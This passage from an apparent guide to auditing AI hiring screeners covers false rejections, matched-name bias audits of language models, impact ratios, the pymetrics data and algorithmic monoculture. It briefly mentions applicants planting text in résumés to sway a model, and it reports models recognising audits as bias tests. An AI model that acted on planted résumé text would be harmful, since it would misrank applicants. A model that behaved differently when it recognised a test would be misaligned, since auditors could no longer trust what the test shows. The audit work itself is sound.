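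Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%. Having the model vote with two very small models cut the bias to between 23% and 30%. Voting is the less attractive remedy, because the small models lack the bias partly because they have no firm preference. Castleman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than either, often picked the less-qualified applicant. Adding such small models may therefore make screening fairer but worse at recognising qualifications, so an employer should measure both effects by testing before and after the change.

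The employer should also keep the résumé separate from its instructions to the model, to reduce the effect of text that applicants plant to sway the model.

### Twenty people the employer never sees

Suppose 2,400 people apply for a job and 200 of them are qualified. The screener passes 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the rest.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 | 200 |
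| Not qualified | 220 | 1,980 | 2,200 |
| Total | 400 | 2,000 | 2,400 |

The recruiters receive 400 applications, of which 180 are good. They will notice the 220 poor ones and may complain about them, but not the 20 false rejections, because nobody opens the 2,000 rejected applications and 99% of those rejections were correct.

The screener handles 2,160 of the 2,400 applicants correctly, an overall accuracy of 90%. A screener that rejected everybody would be right about 2,200 of them, an accuracy of almost 92%. An employer therefore learns very little from a vendor that quotes only overall accuracy. The employer should ask what share of qualified applicants the screener rejects, and how the vendor knows who was qualified.

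The complaints about the 220 unqualified applicants could also make matters worse by leading the employer to raise the cut-off. Suppose the screener then passes 70% of the qualified applicants and 3% of the rest. The shortlist shrinks to 206 people, 140 of them qualified, so the qualified share rises from 45% to 68%. The recruiters would be pleased with the new shortlist, but they couldn't tell from their own experience that the number of false rejections had tripled to 60.

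Criterion validity measures how often a model picks the better of two applicants. It can't directly replace the 90% in this example because the number of false rejections also depends on the cut-off. A model could order every pair correctly and still reject half of the qualified applicants if the cut-off is too high. To estimate the false-rejection rate for its own screener, an employer has to send résumés that meet the requirements through the whole system, including the cut-off, and count how many are rejected.

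### Qualifications and job performance

Even a screener with no false rejections in such a test might not find the people who would do the job best, because the tests take the job description as the standard. If the description requires a degree that makes no difference to the work, a screener that always enforces that requirement gets a perfect score. Roy and colleagues say their experiments don't establish whether scores predict employment outcomes.

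Hiring records can't fully settle the question either. An employer can compare its employees' screening scores with their later performance, but it has no performance data for the people it rejected. If the cut-off was 60, the employer can't tell whether applicants who scored 55 would have done as well as those who scored 75. Performance ratings also come from managers, who have their own biases.

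Vendors have published little on whether their models pick the better-qualified applicant. Castleman and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only one of 18 companies selling algorithmic pre-employment assessments had published validation studies of its models.

An employer could test this by advancing a small random group of applicants from below the cut-off, having interviewers judge them without seeing the scores, and tracking how those it hires perform. This would take a year or more, and a firm that fills five posts a year would never have enough cases. A large employer with thousands of hires could do it, but would have to interview some applicants it would otherwise have rejected.

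## Testing for discrimination with matched applications

A screener that reliably finds qualified applicants can still treat two equally qualified people differently because of their names. A matched-application audit tests for this by submitting applications that are identical except for one cue, usually the name, and comparing the decisions. If applications with one set of names consistently do worse, the names must be the reason.

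A matched-application audit detects what American law calls disparate treatment. It can't detect a neutral rule that excludes more of one group than another, such as a penalty for career breaks, because both applications in a pair contain the same career break. Detecting such a rule requires data on real applicants.

### The human baseline

In earlier American studies, researchers sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. But no two actors are alike, and the actors knew what the study was for, which could change how they behaved. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), used paper résumés instead. They sent nearly 5,000 in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly assigned each one a name, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth certificates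 and then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people didn't identify them as Black names, although both are statistically distinctive ones.

Applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names needed to send about 15. The gap in callback rates was about 3.2 percentage points.

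Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Employers responded to 24% of the applications within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so there can be a good deal of discrimination even when the average gap is zero.

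### Fourteen models in the recruiter's place

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of experiment on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one profile at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The team then compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs.

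In the table, a positive gap favours White or male applicants, and "n.s." means the gap is not statistically significant. The last column shows how often the model gave different answers for the Black and White names in a pair.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) | Black–White pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
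| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | no data | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
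| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names and men. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap, and none favoured men. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected a bias the models had learned from their training text, then moved them towards neutrality. That fits OpenAI's models, which went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. However, the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the trend is a bit fragile because it starts from a single 2023 model.

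GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, its answers favored the applicant with the White name 953 times and the applicant with the Black name 443 times. The gap is the difference between those two counts divided by the total number of pairs, or (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

To see whether this could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers. If neither race had an advantage, these should split about evenly, like 1,396 coin tosses. With b pairs that favour one group and c that favour the other, the test computes

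χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5 Turbo this is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 185.6. Without a real gap, a value above 3.84 would turn up only 5% of the time, and one of 185.6 practically never. Claude 3 Haiku's split of 1,099 to 1,183 gives about 3.0, so its gap could well be chance. (The four pairs for one job aren't fully independent, but the results held when the team allowed for that.)

Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 Turbo as more biased than human recruiters. The model favored applicants with White names over those with Black names by 2.12 percentage points, and they put the recruiters' gap at 1.6 points within employers. But the headline figure from Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, so it's safer to say that the model was about as biased as the humans. How serious the model's gap looks also depends on whether one compares acceptances or rejections. The model accepted 91% of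 applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. But because it rejected so few, the same gap meant that applicants with Black names were rejected about a quarter more often than those with White names.

The last column of the table may matter more to an individual applicant than the average gap. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant racial gap, yet it gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs. It accepted only 13% of applicants, so more than 40% of those it accepted under a White name were rejected under the paired Black name, and the reverse was just as common. Some of this is probably random variation between requests. Submitting the same application twice under the same name would show how much.

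### Five newer models and no clear gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. Vohra and Ravikiran had planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each field and form of answer. About two would look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction, after which none of the 36 gaps was significant. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rates of yes answers for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data make a gap of more than half a point unlikely.

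Because finding no gap means little if the test couldn't have detected one, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. After collecting more hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 positions in hiring, but not a penalty that small in lending or triage.

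Researchers also had to deal with models recognising that they were being tested. Four identical résumés under names associated with different races are an obvious test, and when asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all four applicants equal every time. The models did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of hidden prejudice. Ties are a reasonable answer to identical résumés, but they can't be used to predict what the models would do with different ones.

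The informative rankings came from disguised sets, in which the four résumés differed in quality. The names were rotated so that each racial group had each level of quality equally often. When asked an open question about these sets, the models mentioned a bias test only 2% of the time. When "a test of fairness" was one of the listed options, they chose it for 70% of the disguised sets. They also chose it for 74% of sets with no racial difference, so the list of options probably suggested the answer.

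In the disguised sets, being listed first moved applicants up 0.11 positions in the ranking. This was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

### Why studies reach different verdicts

Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap. These results can be reconciled, because a name can change a yes-or-no answer only if the application is close to the model's threshold. Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs covered thousands of jobs and must have included many borderline cases, while Vohra and Ravikiran reused 12 hiring profiles under different names, of which perhaps few were borderline. Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings also slightly favoured Black names in four of the five models. Current models probably have a small preference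 for Black names or none, at least with short prompts like these.

The studies also asked different questions, and that can reverse the verdict on a single model. An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100, as they explain in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women about 0.45 points more than men, although it favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. (The résumés differed too, so the form of the answer may not be the whole explanation.)

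An and colleagues also found that, on a 100-point scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men and Black men 0.30 points below them. With a cut-off of 80, these small gaps would raise Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. An audit that compared only Black with White applicants would have missed most of these differences, because the two effects nearly cancel out.

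In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe their 2024 experiment, in which White names did better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Each test compared selection rates for one model and one occupation, so the figure doesn't mean that White applicants were preferred 85% of the time. The three models were embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can measure how similar a résumé is to a job description. They don't answer questions like a chatbot, so the result provides little evidence about general-purpose models. To mirror the American population, the team chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, and this difference in frequency may explain part of the gap.

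Forced choices tend to produce the largest gender gaps. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which applicant was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 picked women more often than men. When the models scored the same CVs one at a time, the difference was negligible. If a model must choose between two applicants it would score equally, even a slight preference can determine the result. This is a good reason to allow ties.

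In Rozado's test, 21 of the 22 models also favoured the CV listed first, which was chosen 63.5% of the time. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, tended to choose the second CV, so an employer can't assume which position a model will favour. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and gave each label equally often to male and female candidates, the gender gap disappeared.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 whether to hire an applicant and, separately, how much to pay them. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less money, so a test of hiring decisions alone would have missed the difference in pay.

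### When the prompt resembles a real vacancy

Gao and colleagues showed the models a company name, job title, location and date, but no job requirements. A real prompt contains much more, and the extra text can create bias that a simple test doesn't show.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias when short prompts told the models not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same instruction not to discriminate. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

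The largest gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Meta's job description included phrases about diversity, but removing them made little difference, so the cause remains unclear. These gaps are several times as large as the human baseline and run in the opposite direction, but American law prohibits them just as much.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender cue changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

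Removing names helps, but other details can reveal the same information. Some models favoured anonymous applicants who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige and region, so race may not be the only reason. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by neutralising the model's internal representations of race and gender. This requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model normally doesn't have.

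The wording of the job advertisement may also affect an audit's results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six freely downloadable models play job seekers and rate their interest in an advertisement. When the advertisement used coded exclusionary language, Black personas gave the lowest scores, about 6.8 out of 10 for both men and women. These scores concern who would apply, not whom a model would select, so they are only indirect evidence about audits. A name can also influence the result earlier, if a model summarizes each résumé before scoring it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tests this with résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

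### Age, disability and language

The audits described so far mostly cover race and gender, although Mobley's lawsuit is also about age and disability. Kline and colleagues found that human recruiters' response rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for applicants whose high school graduation date implied they were over 40. None of these audits of language models measured the effect of implied age.

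Age is hard to test. If an auditor changes a graduation date from 2015 to 1990, the older applicant needs either 25 more years of experience, which makes the résumés unequal, or a 25-year gap. A reasonable compromise is to give both applicants the same recent jobs and leave out any earlier ones, as many older applicants do.

The published evidence points towards a penalty for disability. Wilson and Caliskan mention research in which résumés with disability-related awards did worse than résumés with no award, even though an award ought to help. Karvonen and Marks cite another study, from 2025, that found bias against candidates with disabilities.

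A model that treats names fairly could still discriminate by dialect. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect, but responded more favorably when a person's race was stated outright. A résumé rarely contains much dialect, but a cover letter or the transcript of a recorded interview may.

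None of these audits tested applicants who write English as a second language. A 2024 audit of ChatGPT by Lippens, which Rozado summarises, found ethnic discrimination mainly in jobs with good conditions or high language requirements, so the model may have treated a foreign name as a sign of weak English. An employer could test how a model scores second-language writers by giving it the same qualifications in fluent and in slightly unidiomatic English. A lower score for the unidiomatic version might be fair for a copywriting job, but it would be hard to defend for a warehouse job.

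### Running an audit

An employer first needs to know how many pairs to test. The margin of error for the gap is roughly 1.96 × √(d ÷ n), where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs in which the two applications get different answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this gives about 0.3 percentage points, which matches the published interval of 1.82 to 2.43. If 6% of 1,000 pairs got different answers, the margin would be 1.5 points, and the audit could easily miss a one-point gap. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 9,200 pairs, which would cost about $20 to $390 at the prices Eightfold paid in its own test.

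For a screener that ranks applicants, the comparison should be disguised. Four sets might look like this, with the same four résumés each time:

| Set | Strongest résumé | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White name | Black name | Hispanic name | Asian name |
| 2 | Black name | White name | Asian name | Hispanic name |
| 3 | Hispanic name | Asian name | White name | Black name |
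| 4 | Asian name | Hispanic name | Black name | White name |

Each of the four sets looks like an ordinary shortlist, but across the sets, every résumé appears once with a name from each group. The order of the résumés also has to rotate, or auditors can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of its place in the list.

The rest of the audit could go as follows:

1. Test the whole screener, with real job descriptions, the company's usual text, any summarising step and the actual cut-off. Include many different résumés close to the cut-off, because those are the ones a name can tip over.
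2. Use many names per group, and add controls. Submit some applications twice under the same name to measure random variation, and some with no name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that a Gemini model marked down an underqualified résumé under Black, Hispanic and White names alike, which a comparison between named groups could miss.
3. Ask in several forms, such as a yes or no, a score and a ranking with ties allowed. The form that the employer actually uses counts most, but the others show whether a good result would survive a change of settings.
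4. Decide before looking at the results which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable. Include combinations such as Black men, and correct for the number of comparisons.
5. Check that every group received equally good applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, a scheduling mistake gave Black names weaker applications, and an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points shrank to 0.01 once they compared like with like.
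6. Plant a gap of known size. For example, change some "yes" answers for one group to "no" in a copy of the results, so that the group falls 2 points behind, and run the analysis again. If it doesn't report a gap of about 2 points, a finding of "no discrimination" from the same analysis is worthless.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model, and after any substantial change to the prompt or cut-off. An employer that had moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini would have gone from favouring White applicants to favouring Black ones, and its old audit would have described a screener it no longer used.

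## Measuring who is rejected once the system is in use

An employer has to examine the screener's decisions on real applicants, for each job and group, to find the neutral rules that a matched-application audit misses. The employer also needs a way to check the rejections themselves.

### The impact ratio and its test

The usual starting point is the impact ratio, which compares a group's selection rate, s, with the rate of the most-selected group, S:

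Impact ratio = s ÷ S

A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule. With few applicants, a low ratio can easily be bad luck, so auditors also test whether the gap is larger than chance would normally produce:

z = (S − s) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/N))

Here n and N are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues say a position has adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant.

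The result depends heavily on which applications go into the calculation. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 for White applicants | 3.1 |
| Job B | 56 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.70 for Black applicants | 3.6 |
| Both jobs pooled | 136 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 0.97 for Black applicants | 0.4 |

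The screener fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs, but in opposite directions, so the failures cancel out in the pooled figure. A vendor that published only that figure would appear to have a fair product, even though the screener disadvantages Black applicants for job B. The federal guidelines measure adverse impact separately for each job, but the official example for New York City's bias audits appears to merge data from many positions and employers.

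Splitting the data by job makes the samples smaller, so the results are rarely clear. If only 20 people from each group applied for job B and the screener selected 11 Black and 16 White applicants, the ratio would be 0.69 but z only 1.7. An employer with few applicants can combine data from repeated vacancies for the same job, as long as the screener and cut-off stayed the same.

The ratio also changes with the cut-off. A gap of 3 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.95 if the screener selects 60% of the favoured group, but 0.70 if it selects only 10%. An employer that raises the cut-off to get a shorter shortlist should recalculate the ratio, even if it changed nothing else.

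### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest study of this kind covers the vendor pymetrics from December 2018 to December 2022. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under their agreement with pymetrics, the vendor could have confidential company information removed before publication but could not veto the findings.

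Pymetrics used trained classifiers, not a language model, to score how applicants played online games. On average it recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The study treats the others as rejected, because a recruiter with more than 2,000 applications is unlikely to look at people the software didn't recommend. The assumption is reasonable, but the team had no data on what the employers did next.

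With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, comfortably above the threshold, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data. The separate positions look worse:

| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
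|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to allow for gaps that arise by luck among so many positions. It requires stronger evidence for each position so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. For Black applicants, that would be at most about four of the 82. The corrected figure better describes the vendor as a whole, but the uncorrected one still matters to an individual employer because a regulator investigating a single position has no reason to correct for the other 771.

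Both percentages cover only the positions where enough applicants had stated their race, not all 1,746. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and the team expects that this hid further cases. Adverse impact against Black applicants also varied by job type. After correction, it appeared in 16.7% of computer and mathematical positions and 3.1% of sales positions.

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The Stanford HAI summary, which the research team wrote, wrongly gives 26% as the share of Black applicants rather than of their applications. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, makes the same mistake, although the article reports the number correctly. The summary also says that the tools "increase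 racial bias". The study can't show an increase, because recruiters did not judge the same applicants without the software.

If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced. Those rejections were not necessarily all mistaken or illegal, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and an employer may be able to justify the procedure.

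The method carries over to language models, but the percentages don't, because they come from different technology and a much higher selection rate than a typical shortlist. The games contained no names, colleges or addresses, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, yet disparities still appeared with real applicants. A résumé contains far more information that correlates with race than the games did. Passing a matched-application audit doesn't guarantee that an employer's impact ratios will be acceptable.

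If the audit finds no problem, but the ratio for a job is 0.7, applicants' names probably aren't the cause. The screener may be penalising something more common in one group, or the groups may differ in how many applicants meet the requirements. The employer can have a recruiter who hasn't seen the scores check which applicants in a sample from each group meet the requirements, then calculate the ratio among only those who do, where any remaining gap would be hard to justify.

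### Rejected everywhere

More than 500,000 people in the pymetrics data applied for several positions, which makes it possible to see whether the same people failed repeatedly. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. (Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the second figure describes about 21 of them.)

Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with those expected if the decisions for each position were independent. They used each position's own rejection rate, but the average of 41.8% gives a rough estimate. An applicant would have about a 3% chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected for all four of four positions, and less than a 0.02% chance of being rejected for all ten of ten. Repeated rejection was more common than independent decisions would produce for every number of applications the team examined.

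This is partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so models that gave the results similar weights rejected the same people. In the extreme case, two companies used the identical model. Only 42 models were shared by several companies, and very few applicants encountered one of those at two employers, so Lichtenberg is wrong to say, as a general rule, that applicants to two client companies get "the same score, twice".

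The same calculation on Kline and colleagues' field experiment with fictitious résumés showed no excess of repeated rejections. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison seems to be weak evidence for this, because the résumés were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Suppose that every employer decides separately, and that half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any employer and the other half a 64% chance. The average is still 42%, but about 8.5% of applicants would be rejected all four times they applied, compared with 3% if everyone had the same 42% chance. Some of the excess could therefore consist of several sound judgements about the same weak applicant, but we can't tell how much without data on applicants' quality.

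In a simulation, the team had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was rejected by all of them. But people don't apply for every job, and when the simulation used only models connected with an applicant's actual choices, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. A recommendation only means that a recruiter may read the application.

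### The argument over algorithmic monoculture

Repeated rejection is the main worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers use the same or similar screening algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 of "algorithmic leviathans" that could shut people out of an entire sector. They object to this exclusion even if the people excluded have no race, sex or other social category in common. If every employer uses software that misreads an applicant's unusual résumé, the applicant can't get around the mistake by applying elsewhere, as they could if a single recruiter had misread it.

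The same applicants can be rejected everywhere even if employers don't share a whole screener. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that sharing components, such as training data, also makes systems fail the same people. To measure this, they divided the observed share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems decided independently. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. On three standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, and the method of adaptation made a considerable difference.

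Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger of firms sharing screening software is exaggerated. They argue mainly that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the software. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the second firm hires the runner-up, so rejection by the first firm doesn't mean rejection by both. If rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left without a job, whether or not the ranking is shared.

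They also doubt that a shared algorithm makes the exclusion of a whole social group more likely. A shared algorithm does have this effect if every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, but when the biases are milder, separate algorithms can exclude a group that a single one would not. A single algorithm also lets regulators find and correct bias in one place.

This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it is less convincing about screening as employers practise it. Hedden and Raghavan assume that firms rank everyone and go down the list until they fill their jobs, whereas a screener with a cut-off rejects everyone below it, and a firm may readvertise or leave the post empty. They mention such frictions but don't model them. Their argument also doesn't help a qualified applicant who loses a job to someone else because of a two-column résumé.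 They reply to the related worry that the same people would remain jobless year after year by pointing out that a decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent performance, but neither would prevent a rejection caused by a résumé's layout.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms bring more information into the market. Each employer may rationally prefer a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own, yet employers as a group may then hire worse people, because two independent opinions contain more information than one opinion used twice. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms picked better people than a shared algorithm of the same accuracy. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate scores did best. They admit that such an average may not be practical, and competing employers seem unlikely to pool their recruiters'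 judgements to build one.

### Whether language models make it likelier

Employers that switch from purpose-built classifiers to general language models will probably make more similar decisions about whom to reject. A few developers supply the models, and two rival vendors may send their customers' résumés to the same model. Models from different developers also resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models are highly correlated, including in the mistakes they make, and names hiring as a setting where this could systematically screen people out.

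*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten developers in 76 occupations. Each model saw a vacancy and two invented career profiles and had to choose which candidate to call back. The study tested each model both as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and after post-training, in which the developer teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers.

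A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called them back less than half the time. If each model's result were a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% after post-training. The higher figure is the relevant one because employers use post-trained models.

Most of the increase seems to come from the models getting better at the task. After post-training, how well a candidate's background matched the vacancy explained more of the models' choices, and their decisions became much more correlated for reasons unrelated to race, sex or age. Competent recruiters would also agree when one candidate plainly fits the job better.

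Agreement looks harmful when it comes to age. After post-training, the models became 3.6 percentage points less likely to call back candidates whose graduation dates implied that they were over 45, relative to those who appeared to be under 35. Eight of the ten models moved in this direction. Older candidates were excluded 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. This helps fill the gap left by the audits of names. However, the team changed only the graduation date, so older candidates may have looked short of experience for their age.

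The experiment probably overstates how similar real screeners would be. All ten models received the same prompt and had to choose between two people, while employers write different prompts and set different cut-offs. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the profiles were lists of facts instead of full résumés. Language models make monoculture more likely, but how much more depends on whether vendors also reuse the same instructions. An individual employer can't see monoculture in its own data. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how correlated different firms' biases are.

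### Checking the people who were turned away

An employer's records are a poor guide to false rejections because they show only how the people it hired did in the job. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the screener scores foreign degrees too low, a new model trained on the employer's successful hires would probably do the same.

The simplest remedy is to take a random sample of rejected applications and have a person assess them. In the earlier example, a screener rejected 2,000 of 2,400 applicants, and 20 of the rejections, or 1%, were false. If the employer checks n random rejections, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% at

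n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

so the employer must check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that takes 10 hours, compared with 67 hours for all 2,000. If 5% of rejections were false, 59 checks would be enough, but if only 0.1% were, it would take almost 3,000.

Finding no false rejections in a sample of 300 suggests that fewer than 1% of rejections are false, but in the example, a rate of 1% meant that the screener had rejected a tenth of all qualified applicants. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the employer found three false rejections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, or 4 to 58 of 2,000 rejected applicants.

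Still, finding one false rejection can help the employer find others, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If the recruiter finds a good engineer whose résumé lost half its text in extraction, the employer can search for every other file with the same layout and reconsider those applicants.

The sample has to include the whole range of scores. Most false rejections may be just below the cut-off, but checking only those applications would miss the engineer whose garbled résumé scored 5. An employer can add extra files near the cut-off if it counts them separately. The recruiter should see the original documents, with rejected and accepted files mixed together and the scores removed, so that she doesn't know which ones the screener rejected. A small employer can build up its sample of 300 over several vacancies, as long as it doesn't change the screener in between.

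Reading a rejected applicant's file shows whether they appear to meet the requirements, but only an interview can show whether the employer would have hired them. Interviews cost much more, so it makes sense to read hundreds of files and advance a few rejected applicants to interview at random. This also weakens monoculture. If every employer randomly advanced 1% of its rejected applicants, someone rejected by ten screeners would have almost a 10% chance of getting past at least one of them. Creel has argued for randomisation by individual firms for much this reason.

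### Exploration in hiring

With a random draw, as much effort goes to hopeless applications as to promising ones. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) proposes a more selective method and tests it on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés.

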